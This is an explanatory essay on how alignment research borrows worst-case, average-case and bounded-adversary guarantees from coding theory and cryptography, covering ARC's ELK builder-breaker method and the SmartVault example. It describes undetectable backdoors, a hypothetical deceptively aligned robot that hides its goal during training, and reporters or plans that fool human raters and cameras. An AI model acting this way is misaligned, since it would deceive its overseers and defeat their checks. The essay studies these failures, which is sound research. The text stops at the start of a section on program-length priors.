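# Worst-case and average-case guarantees that AI alignment borrows from theoretical computer science

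## What worst-case, average-case and bounded-adversary guarantees promise

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, including in situations that nobody tested. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what algorithms can do and what resources they need. In cryptography, one of its subfields, researchers consider a cipher broken once a single feasible attack exists, however unlikely anyone is to stumble on it. Some alignment researchers judge training and oversight schemes the same way, rejecting a scheme if any model, input or opponent of a stated kind could defeat it. Their results range from theorems to informal arguments, and nearly all of them use a small set of terms from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

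A worst-case standard makes most sense where one bad action could do great harm. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) separates low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where developers must avoid the worst failures. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to finding those failures. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, current methods for estimating the probability of a rare disaster depend on finding inputs that cause one, and the space of possible inputs may be too large to search thoroughly.

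### Quantifiers and adversaries

Suppose a system f produces, for each input x, an output f(x) that is either acceptable or not. A worst-case guarantee has the form "for every x in a stated class, f(x) is acceptable". The class may instead consist of models that training could produce, or of opponents in a game. An average-case guarantee has the weaker form "for x sampled from a stated probability distribution D, f(x) is acceptable with probability at least 1 − ε".

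A system that takes 100-bit inputs and fails on exactly one of them has a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if all inputs are equally likely. No feasible amount of random testing would tell it apart from a perfect system, but it still has no worst-case guarantee. Under a distribution that puts half its weight on the bad input, it fails half the time. An average-case guarantee is therefore useful only to the extent that the distribution D it assumes matches the inputs the system receives in practice.

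Computer scientists usually express "for every" as an adversary, an imagined opponent who picks the worst member of the class. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which an attacker plants a backdoor in a function, a hidden change in its output on one secret input called the trigger, and a defender tries to notice when the trigger arrives. They call their adversary "shorthand for a universal quantifier". The defender needs a detection strategy that works for every distribution D and every original function f. After f is chosen, the trigger is drawn at random from D, and the attacker picks whichever backdoored function is worst for the defender given that trigger. The defender must win with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over the draw. The definition is therefore worst-case in the distribution and in both functions,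 but average-case in the trigger. If the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f, there are very simple classes of function for which no defender could do better than random guessing.

An adversary model specifies what an opponent knows, may choose and can compute. In the backdoor game, the attacker knows the detection strategy, chooses everything except the trigger, and has no limit on computation. A bounded adversary has only a stated amount of computation, usually polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With this bound, a guarantee "for every" adversary covers fewer opponents, so it is weaker and often much easier to achieve.

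### A worked case: sending bits over a noisy channel

Error-correcting codes show how much turns on the choice of adversary, because here mathematicians know the thresholds. A sender encodes a message of k bits as a longer codeword of n bits and transmits it over a channel that may flip some of the bits. The receiver tries to recover the message. The ratio k/n is the rate of the code. A family of codes has positive rate if k/n stays above some fixed constant as n grows, so that redundancy never swallows the message. Unique decoding means that the receiver ends up with one message, the right one. The three kinds of guarantee then look like this, with p for the fraction of bits that the channel may flip:

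- Worst case: for every message and every pattern of at most pn flips, the receiver recovers the message.
- Average case: for every message, if each bit flips independently with probability p, the receiver recovers the message with high probability.
- Bounded adversary: for every polynomial-time channel that flips at most a fraction p of the bits, the probability of a wrong decoding is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or one over any other polynomial in n.

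The worst-case threshold is 1/4 because of a classical theorem, the Plotkin bound. It implies that among any 2n + 1 strings of n bits, some two differ in fewer than n/2 places. When n is 1,000, even a code for 11-bit messages has 2,048 codewords, more than 2,001, so some two of them, x and x′, differ in at most 499 places. If they differ in exactly 499 and the sender transmits x, a channel that can flip 250 bits can choose them all from the places where x and x′ differ. The received word is then 250 flips from x and 249 from x′, so the channel could also have produced it from x′. The receiver therefore can't tell which message was sent, however much computing power it has.

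At any positive rate, the number of codewords grows exponentially with n, so every sufficiently long code contains such a pair. For any fraction of errors below the 1/4 threshold, *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes codes of positive rate that correct that fraction and can be encoded and decoded in polynomial time.

Random errors are far easier to correct than adversarial ones. *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels* (Guruswami and Smith, 2010) recounts that Claude Shannon modelled the channel as a random process with known probabilities, while Richard Hamming limited only the number of errors. In Shannon's model, if each bit flips independently with probability p, reliable transmission is possible at any rate below the channel's capacity, 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The capacity is about 0.19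 at p = 1/4 and about 0.03 at p = 0.4, and reaches zero only at p = 1/2.

The difference comes from where the flips fall. With the same two codewords, noise at p = 0.4 flips about 400 bits, many more than the 250 that ruined the transmission above, but it scatters them, so only about 200 fall in the 499 places where x and x′ differ. The received word is then roughly 400 flips from x and 500 from x′, so choosing the nearer codeword still gives x.

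That tolerance holds only while the noise is random. Guruswami and Smith point out that some codes which reach Shannon's capacity against independent flips fail badly when errors come in long bursts, even though bursts aren't malicious. Hamming's codes don't assume the noise is random, but they have a lower error threshold and a lower rate.

### What a bounded channel gives back

In 1994 Richard Lipton proposed a channel model in which an adversary limited to polynomial-time computation chooses the errors. For this model, Micali, Peikert and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*, constructed binary codes of positive rate that allow unique decoding at an error rate of 1/2 − γ, for any constant γ above zero. Limiting the adversary's computation therefore lets the receiver correct errors over almost the whole range of rates that is correctable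 under random noise.

The result depends on every part of the setup. The sender holds a secret key for a digital signature scheme, and the receiver knows the matching public key. The sender also keeps a counter t, which goes up by one with each message. The channel may choose the messages, see every codeword, and have all the information the receiver has. It may have more computing power than the receiver, but it must run in polynomial time and may not drop or reorder messages. The only mathematical assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs.

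The construction relies on list decoding, in which the receiver settles for a short list of candidates that includes the right message. Efficient list decoding works up to error rates near 1/2 even against an unbounded channel. What remains is to pick the right entry:

1. The sender attaches the counter t to the message m, signs the pair, and encodes message, counter and signature together as one codeword.
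2. The receiver list-decodes the corrupted word and discards every candidate whose signature does not verify.
3. Among the candidates that remain, the receiver takes the one with the largest counter.

The third step deals with old messages, which signatures alone would not rule out. The channel cannot produce a new signed message, but it may be able to alter the received word so that an old message, with its genuine signature, appears in the list.

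The proof is a reduction, the typical form of argument in cryptography. Suppose some polynomial-time channel caused wrong decodings with more than negligible probability. Micali and colleagues put that channel inside a program that imitates the sender and receiver and can request signatures. A wrong decoding gives the program a valid signature on a message and counter that nobody signed, which is a forgery. Any efficient channel that defeats the code could therefore be used to forge signatures efficiently.

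The gain requires a lower code rate. With the best list-decodable codes that Micali and colleagues cite, the rate is proportional to γ⁴, so halving the distance to 1/2 cuts the guaranteed rate about sixteenfold. They acknowledge that this rate falls short of Shannon's limit.

Micali and colleagues prove that limiting the channel's computation is not enough by itself to get past the limit of 1/4. They drop one feature of the setup at a time and show that the limit returns. If neither side keeps any state, the channel can let one message through untouched and then push the next codeword to a midpoint between the two codewords; the receiver would have seen the same thing had the messages come in the opposite order. If the sender has no secret, the channel can run the encoding procedure itself until it finds a codeword close to the real one. If the channel has unlimited computation and the receiver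 keeps no state or secret, the channel can search every nearby word for one that the receiver would decode wrongly.

Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Error Detection and Correction in a Computationally Bounded World*, study codes whose only setup is a random seed visible to everyone, including the channel. Some randomness is necessary because, for any fixed code, an efficient attacker could have one bad message and one bad error pattern built in. The public seed prevents that attack, but the limit on the fraction of errors stays at 1/4, since the channel can still encode a second random message and corrupt the transmission to a point midway between the two codewords. Below that limit, these codes achieve a better rate than codes for unbounded channels, about 0.037 compared with about zero near p = 1/4. Their construction for this whole range requires the channel to choose the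 message before it sees the seed. Lu, Silbak and Wichs (2025), in *Binary Codes for Computationally Bounded Errors Under Standard Crypto Assumptions*, remove that restriction while still relying on well-studied assumptions.

Limiting the information available to a channel can help where limiting its computation does not. Guruswami and Smith let the encoder make private random choices and consider a channel whose error pattern can depend on the code and the message but not on those choices. They achieve Shannon's capacity with efficient unique decoding against every such pattern, with no bound on the channel's computation. If the errors can depend on the codeword and there is no setup, the limit of 1/4 returns even for a very simple channel that determines each flip from the current bit and a little internal state.

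| Channel | What it knows | What it can compute | Unique decoding at positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random flips | nothing | nothing | p below 1/2 |
| Fixed error pattern | code and message, but not the encoder's random choices | unlimited | p below 1/2 |
| Public seed | everything the sender and receiver know | polynomial time | p below 1/4 |
| Signed and numbered messages | everything except the sender's secret key | polynomial time | p below 1/2 |
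| Hamming's channel | code and codeword | unlimited | p below 1/4 |

### Why the bounded guarantees are conditional

The limit of 1/4 against an unbounded channel is proved unconditionally. The recovery of 1/2 against a bounded one depends on the existence of one-way functions, which nobody has proved. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, explain that cryptography as a whole depends on the same assumption, since without one-way functions there are no digital signatures and no data encryption of the usual kind. If someone found a fast way to invert every candidate function, the reduction above would still be correct, but the guarantee would be worthless.

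Even a proof of P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in the subject, would not remove the condition. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve, and NP is the class whose "yes" answers they can check given a suitable proof. If P ≠ NP, then for some problems in NP every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some inputs. But a cipher needs the attacker's problem to be hard on random instances, because its users generate keys at random.

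A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. This is among the hardest problems in NP, and no one knows an efficient algorithm that handles every network. But if a coin toss decides whether each pair of points is linked, a large network will almost certainly contain four points that are all linked to one another, which rules out three colours. A computer can find such a group quickly, so an algorithm that looks for one and answers "no" is right on nearly every large network of this kind.

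Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, considered what would follow if this gap held throughout NP. The blog post *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) summarises the possibilities he described, each consistent with what mathematicians have proved. In one, Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case and easy on average. In another, Pessiland, hard random problems exist but one-way functions do not, so people can generate hard problems but not together with their solutions. Cryptography fails in both, since the owner of a key needs such a solution. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist as a long-standing open question. They report that, under standard assumptions, one broad family of proof techniques cannot establish this implication.

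"Easy on average" needs a careful definition because a harmless change of machine can raise an algorithm's mean running time from polynomial to exponential. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of length n except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the mean is about n² + 1. On a machine that squares all running times, the one bad input alone adds 2ⁿ to the mean. Leonid Levin's definition, which Bogdanov and Trevisan adopt in an equivalent form, avoids this problem by requiring slower inputs to be rarer. For some constant c above zero, the probability that the algorithm needs more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ.

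If an alignment scheme relies on some computation being too hard for a model, its designers likewise have to argue that the computation is hard on the cases the model will encounter. Worst-case hardness is not enough to show this.

Computational hardness can also work against the people doing the checking. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that efficient observers learn nothing from reading its code that they couldn't learn from running it. Christiano and colleagues use a precise but weaker version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of equal size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them was obfuscated. They show, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are then some backdoors that no polynomial-time defender can detect, even with the complete description of the function. The bound on computation limits the defender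 here, whereas in the coding example it limited the attacker and helped the receiver. This difference matters a great deal for any scheme that proposes to inspect a model's weights, because the inspector is the defender.

### Deceptive, bounded and incoherent adversaries

The opponent that alignment researchers usually have in mind is a trained model with its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how such a model could come to hide that goal, behaving well in training so that it can act on the goal later. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and lists three requirements for it. The model's objective must extend beyond the next training update. The model must understand that training selects it for some objective, and have an idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end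 eventually.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a robot on a three-by-three grid. The developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is corner B. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training rewrites its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B on the other three. A robot that knows these rules and cares about all five runs will choose the second plan. Hubinger and colleagues present deceptive alignment as hypothetical, and the example is a calculation about an imagined agent, so it isn't evidence of how often training produces such an agent. It does show that ordinary means-end reasoning is enough for deceptive alignment once the three conditions hold.

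A misaligned model that performs well on the training distribution D to protect its goal, but fails where that protection is no longer necessary, will still have a low error rate under D. Researchers therefore seek worst-case guarantees here, though the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns against applying the worst case to everything at once. A misaligned model searches for harmful actions that its overseers will miss, so the mere existence of such an action is dangerous. The training process does not search for misaligned models in this way. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half, even if bad models existed elsewhere in the space. The same argument can therefore require a claim about every action but only about most models.

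A bounded adversary may be as purposeful as a deceptively aligned model, but its definition limits its computation, while the usual description of deceptive alignment doesn't specify a limit. A bounded deceiver can still plan and wait for a good time to act. If the relevant assumptions hold, however, it cannot forge a signature or invert a one-way function, and an alignment scheme may be able to exploit that.

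An incoherent adversary is a system whose failures vary from run to run and do not serve one consistent goal, however capable the system is. Intermediate cases are possible. Hubinger and colleagues note that training still puts some pressure on a model's goal if the model mistimes its defections, but very little if it cooperates completely until the threat has passed.

Repeating a question reduces independent random errors but not deliberate ones. If a model gives a wrong yes-or-no answer one time in five, independently on each run, a majority vote over five runs is wrong only about 6% of the time. If a deceptive model deliberately answers a question wrongly, all five runs give the same wrong answer and the vote doesn't help. The 6% figure depends on the errors being independent, which incoherence alone doesn't guarantee. A confusing question may mislead most of the runs together even when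 the model isn't pursuing a goal, much as a burst of noise can defeat an error-correcting code designed for scattered bit flips.

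## Rejecting a scheme on one plausible failure: the Alignment Research Center's standard

Asking a model the same question five times does not help if it gives the same wrong answer each time. It would be better to train the model to report what it knows. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by the theoretical computer scientist Paul Christiano, published a long report on this problem. ARC rejected every solution it considered because each failed in at least one imaginable world.

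Christiano had explained the standard earlier that year in *My research methodology* (2021). He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most techniques for preventing this depend on what neural networks learn and how they generalise, but he wants an algorithm that works regardless. He therefore rules out a training algorithm as soon as he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned model or cannot compete with ordinary training. The story can be improbable, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

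### The builder and the breaker

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, present the method as a game between a builder, who wants a training strategy that works, and a breaker, who wants to defeat it. A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the model works internally and how people judge its behaviour.
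3. The builder describes the model that training ought to produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may ask for more detail, and may argue that the world is inconsistent or that training would find the good model after all.

If the builder's argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another world. If it fails, the builder needs another strategy.

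The builder is trying to establish that there exists a strategy that is safe in every plausible world, a statement with two quantifiers ("there exists" and "every"). One commenter on Christiano's post noted that programming-language researchers handle statements of this form with counterexample-guided search. They pick a candidate, look for a case that defeats it, add that case to a list, then look for a new candidate that survives every case on the list. Each step deals with only one quantifier, which makes the problem much easier.

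A search for counterexamples over well-defined programs can end with a proof that none exists, but ARC's game ends when people have tried hard to find one and failed. Christiano says that he doesn't expect a proof of safety, and that the best outcome would be convincing arguments plus some years of unsuccessful attempts to break the scheme. A strategy that survived the game would therefore still lack a strict worst-case guarantee. Losing the game does show that a strategy has no such guarantee, provided that the world the breaker describes is really possible.

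### The SmartVault, round by round

The report's main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component, the predictor, is a trained model that takes the camera's observations so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted videos rate well.

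Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good as if the AI had stopped a thief. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They reason that the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, because it correctly forecasts what the camera will show afterward. They call the problem of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They propose training a reporter, a second component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

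The builder first tries training the reporter on situations so simple that people are sure of the answers, hoping it will stay honest in harder ones. For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables in which each depends probabilistically on some of the others, so observing a few gives information about the rest. The two nets contain different variables. The predictor might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

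The builder hopes for a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. In this example, it would search the points in space for the diamond and identify which of the person's categories that point belongs to. The breaker's alternative is a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

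The two reporters give the same answers to the training questions, so they have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake. But when the AI finds a plan that fools people, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe. The strategy fails because nothing in it rules out the human simulator. The breaker does not have to show that gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce the loss, would produce one.

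Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but they consider it plausible that a model would reason like one about some things some of the time. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

In the second round, the builder wants better labels than an onlooker's judgement can provide. One person operates the vault and tries to fool another, and the operator then labels what happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer who checks only 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and is penalised in training.

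The breaker replies with a better simulator, which reasons as well as it can using everything in the human Bayes net and so checks all hundred vulnerabilities. In training, this simulator errs only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the direct translator errs too. But if the AI later exploits some fact about transistors that is missing from the human net, the direct translator would report the tampering and the improved simulator wouldn't.

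So the builder proposes to expand what people understand by having AI assistants do scientific research and explain the results. People would then use the new knowledge to operate the vault and label the data. Researchers have suggested several ways to train such assistants safely, including debate between AI systems, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker then supposes that gradient descent acquires some kinds of knowledge with less compute than research does. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A future version might take much less compute to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In that case, assistants trained with a comparable amount of compute can't teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter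 that uses only the concepts people can learn from these assistants will pass every test but miss tampering that depends on the predictor's other knowledge.

The fourth strategy, imitative generalisation, tries to close this gap by searching directly for the change to the human Bayes net that lets people, with AI help, predict the videos best. The breaker answers that the best predictive net may contain no variable for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video but would have no way to label whether the diamond was in the room. Most of the rest of the report is about matching a model's concepts to human ones, which Christiano and colleagues call ontology identification.

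Christiano's earlier post shows how the builder can respond at this point. His first version of the story had an AI that models the world atom by atom. That is impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a physical world that includes the computer itself. But an AI could use a simpler model whose concepts are still alien to people, which raises the same difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues find no training data that separates the two reporters. They then try penalizing the reporter's complexity, running time and other features, but the breaker again finds counterexamples.

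Christiano and colleagues also restrict what the breaker may count as a win. The model must understand the question, its answer must be clearly wrong, and it must know better. If the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because the planned actions will leave a convincing fake, and it can also predict how people use the word "diamond", all three conditions plausibly hold. Borderline cases of tampering or of knowledge don't count. They offer no formal definition of knowledge and argue that they don't need one yet, since every strategy so far has failed in a case where there is little doubt that the model knows better.

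### The requirement that honesty be cheap

ARC compares a proposed solution to ELK with what it calls the unaligned benchmark, the model that developers would train if they had no interest in honest answers. A solution must supply a modified version of this model that can also answer questions, and a procedure for training it with a similar amount of computation. The modified model must run in similar time and achieve a similar loss when it isn't asked any questions. It must also not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

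The breaker wins the third round because of this cost condition. With no budget limit, developers might pay for as much AI-assisted research as it took to understand what the predictor had learned. The breaker describes a world in which that is too expensive, but does not show that the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter however much developers spent.

The condition exists because developers compete. Systems that choose incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may be very effective, and Christiano and colleagues worry that someone would then deploy them despite the danger. An honest alternative that was much slower or less capable might go unused. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people who ask for competitive solutions often just want one that would work even without coordination,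 and don't necessarily believe that developers and governments won't coordinate at all.

The word "similar" doesn't specify how much more a scheme may cost than the benchmark, and Christiano admits that the amount matters. He says that a scheme might survive on paper without anyone knowing whether it costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as the benchmark, and that only experiments could settle this. If the benchmark training run costs $100 million, the first figure adds $1 million and the second $10 billion.

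### The case for the standard, and the odds in 2021

ARC uses such a demanding standard mainly because it fears that methods which work on AI systems of human ability will stop working soon after systems pass that level. An obvious example is a method that depends on the AI being unable to outsmart people. If progress is fast, researchers may get no clear warning and have too little time to invent a replacement. Christiano and colleagues want strategies that keep working however large the models become and whatever they learn.

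Another argument for the standard is convenience. Inventing one story in which an algorithm fails is usually easier than finding out how the algorithm behaves in practice, and researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. They can use toy cases, since a worst-case solution has to handle those too. If every strategy fails, they may still find a simple case that defeats all known approaches and shows why the problem is hard.

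Christiano finds a precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret and only gradually developed formal definitions of security. He concedes that the parallel is imperfect, because a theorist who claims an algorithm is slow on a certain kind of network can in principle write down the whole network, while nobody can fully specify a story about the world.

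In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the probability of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He attributed his 50% estimate that the task is possible to "a soup of optimistic intuitions", and thought it about as likely that theory would yield no big insights and only empirical work would matter. In the ELK report, he gave odds for the narrower problem of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists and 25% that major progress would change the picture within a year. The report notes that its authors disagreed.

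The estimates rest largely on an analogy with mathematics and theoretical computer science, where Christiano argues that problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear understanding of why there isn't one. But researchers in those fields can choose problems that look approachable. Christiano makes this point himself in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), adding that people chose alignment for its importance and that nobody is ensuring the problem is soluble or tractable.

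### What commenters objected to

Several commenters on Christiano's post asked what makes a failure story plausible. One said that under a loose standard, anything logically and physically possible counts as a failure and the method becomes ordinary paranoia, while under a strict standard it becomes a search for schemes that usually work. Christiano replied that this is a spectrum and that he doesn't need to draw a line on it. He said the most plausible remaining failure should become less plausible over time, until it is obviously not worth worrying about.

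The AI researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows when a story of failure is good enough for him to go back to looking for algorithms. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. A commenter who summarised the post for the *Alignment Newsletter* found this hard to apply, because one story seems to rule out any algorithm: the designers overlooked some circumstance, the model learned a rule that fails there, and that circumstance eventually arises. Christiano agreed that he starts with this story. He then asks what the rule is and why it leads the model to kill people rather than make a harmless mistake. He adds detail a limited number of times and either finds a contradiction or accepts the story. He granted that this takes discretion, and the commenter still didn't feel able to reproduce his judgements.

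A real weakness of the standard is that the class of plausible worlds isn't fixed in advance. In the coding problems of the previous section, the class of channels is fixed, so two mathematicians who disagree about whether a channel defeats a code can settle the matter by calculation. Christiano's method lets him shrink the class of plausible worlds when every strategy seems bound to fail. He may add an assumption about the world that makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. This is less of a problem for the SmartVault counterexamples, because they are specific enough for a reader to check each step. A future claim that some scheme has no plausible counterexample would depend much more on the judgement of whoever made it.

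Another commenter doubted that the worst case is easier to work on, because the aim is a claim about all plausible stories, and finding individual stories quickly doesn't establish it. Christiano replied that researchers are still far from having a strategy for which failure stories are hard to find, and until they have one, finding them quickly helps. After that, they would have to look for an argument that no such story can exist, and he expected a larger share of the work to be applied.

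Wei Dai, who has long worked on cryptographic software, said the comparison with cryptography had made him much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it hadn't had the same effect on Christiano. The worry is that systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano thought such failures usually come from attacks the proof never claimed to cover, and that a theorist who tried could describe many of them in advance. He guessed that even for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, either people already knew of a material weakness in the security proof or an interested outsider could find one with moderate effort. If he is right, alignment researchers should examine what a proof assumes. The coding guarantees in the previous section, for example, depended on who held a secret key.

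The disagreement over how strange egregious misalignment would be also bears on Christiano's odds. He feels that if he writes a program and it searches for ingenious ways to kill him, he must have made an avoidable mistake. He would feel the same if unzipping a file caused his computer to send his keystrokes to a stranger. One commenter objected that "strange" is an odd word for the default result of optimising for almost anything, when nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano reworded the passage but kept the intuition. He doesn't have it about every kind of failure. When asked whether engineers should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, he said he would first wonder why that should be possible.

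### Whom the breaker represents

One commenter had designed an AI agent with safety interlocks and asked whether he could dismiss a failure story by assuming that it was very unlikely. The answer depends on why the worst case matters. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons that people tend to confuse, and Shlegeris wrote the post after noticing that he had confused two of them himself.

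The first is that something is searching for the failure. Suppose reviewers catch 99.99% of an AI's harmful plans. If the AI chose among a million harmful plans at random, they would almost always catch the one it picked. But if the AI looks for a plan they will miss, it has a hundred to choose from. Removing some of those hundred achieves little as long as the AI can find one of the others. The rarity of such plans therefore offers little protection, because the AI selects for them.

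The other reason is that most of the available options may be bad even if nothing is searching for bad ones. With gradient descent, the risk depends on how common bad models are (see the previous section). Reducing their number does help in this case, and someone who calls a failure far-fetched deserves an argument about how common it is.

"How common" a kind of model is has to mean how likely training is to produce it, which can differ greatly from its share of all possible models. In the first SmartVault round, a few labelling errors would give the human simulator a lower loss than the direct translator. Training would then tend to produce the human simulator, the dishonest reporter, even though nothing had searched for harm.

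Both situations occur in the SmartVault. The procedure that chooses actions is, in effect, searching for gaps. It is looking only for a highly rated video, but a thorough search will find any plan that fools both the camera and the reporter and scores better than an honest defence. The diamond may therefore be lost if the reporter answers even one kind of question wrongly. The reporter, however, is trained by gradient descent, and the mere existence of a human simulator does little to show that gradient descent will produce one.

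The breaker chooses the world and the bad reporter together. The world represents the designers' ignorance of how future models will work, and the bad reporter represents their ignorance of what gradient descent will find. The process looks hostile, but there is no opponent inside the example. This fits a third reason on Shlegeris's list, which he illustrates with cryptographers, who assume that someone reads every message though they don't think this is usually true. A method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions, and if no method does, they learn that they need some other protection.

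On this reading, a counterexample shows that a strategy has no guarantee, but not how often it would fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the breaker's world has a 10% chance of being real and that training in that world finds the human simulator half the time. ARC's standard rejects the strategy, even though this counterexample accounts for only a 5% chance of failure. A developer choosing among imperfect strategies would want to know that figure, which the game does not provide.

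The human simulator also differs from the deceptively aligned model of the previous section, since it needs no plan and no goal beyond reproducing human judgements. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano questioned how often misaligned systems would have long-term plans and how consistent a deceptive AI's motives would be. He suggested that many misaligned systems might fail in mundane ways, such as by exploiting a loophole to get a good performance review. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* similarly contrasts a "classic schemer", an adversary with unified motives that require control of the world's resources, with AIs that seek rewards for their current actions and generally share no goal from one instance to the next. It considers the second kind easier to defend against, but still very dangerous if they become vastly more capable than people. The lack of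 a long-term goal is only partly reassuring, as the SmartVault's search procedure shows, because a system that seeks only a high rating for the next video will still look for plans that fool the person rating it.

### When average performance is enough

In some settings developers can do without worst-case guarantees. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler divides alignment into two problems. One is oversight, which means judging whether an AI's action was good so that developers can give it a useful training signal. The other is avoiding catastrophes. He credits the division largely to Christiano's blog post *Low-stakes alignment*.

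Under Christiano's definition of the low-stakes setting, only average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. The AI must therefore be unable to corrupt its training or seize resources before people can respond. When conditions change, the model may do badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases and it improves before the losses add up.

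Christiano states the aim as a bound on the total loss compared with an aligned model, which should be at most a constant times ρk√T. Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before new data affects the model. If ρ is $1, k is 1,000, T is a billion and the constant is 1, the bound is about $32 million, or roughly three cents per decision. The bound grows with the square root of T, so the bound per decision falls as T increases. Mathematicians can prove such bounds when the loss function is convex (roughly bowl-shaped). The loss functions of neural networks are not convex, and Christiano only argues that something similar should hold for them.

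The argument fails if a single mistake can be irreversible. A model that fails once in a million decisions will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. If each failure costs a dollar, the total is $1,000, and retraining will lower the failure rate. But if any one failure could kill many people or end human control over the training process, a low average doesn't make the model safe, and retraining afterward can't undo the harm. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the first million decisions is about 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% over a billion decisions would require a failure rate under about one in 100 billion.

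Independence is a generous assumption, too, since a deceptive model could save its first failure for a decision that mattered enough.

The oversight problem remains even when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in thousands of small steps. If people can't tell what the steps are for, they may approve all of them and end up with a terrible outcome. Retraining doesn't help when the same people provide the training signal. An honest reporter would help by telling them what each step does.

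Even a perfect training signal would not be enough where a single failure is catastrophic. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on one might still be deceptively aligned. They hope that the techniques for obtaining such a signal would also help prevent deceptive alignment, since both problems require making training prefer an honest model to a dishonest one with the same loss. For the high-stakes setting, Ziegler and colleagues studied a more direct method, adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it on them. Its success depends on finding the dangerous inputs before they occur in use.

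## Choosing an honest reporter by simplicity or speed

ARC found no training data that separates an honest reporter from a human simulator, so which one a developer gets depends on what else the training process favours. Developers might be able to favour honesty by penalizing the reporter for its length, its running time or some other feature of how it computes answers. ARC's 2021 report describes five such penalties and a counterexample to each, but some of the counterexamples are more convincing than others.

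### Three ways to weigh a program

Preferences for short or fast programs come from the mathematical theory of prediction. Suppose a forecaster has seen a string of bits x and wants to predict the next bit. Many programs print x and then continue differently, so the forecaster must decide how much weight to give each. Let ℓ be a program's length in bits and t the number of steps it takes to print x.

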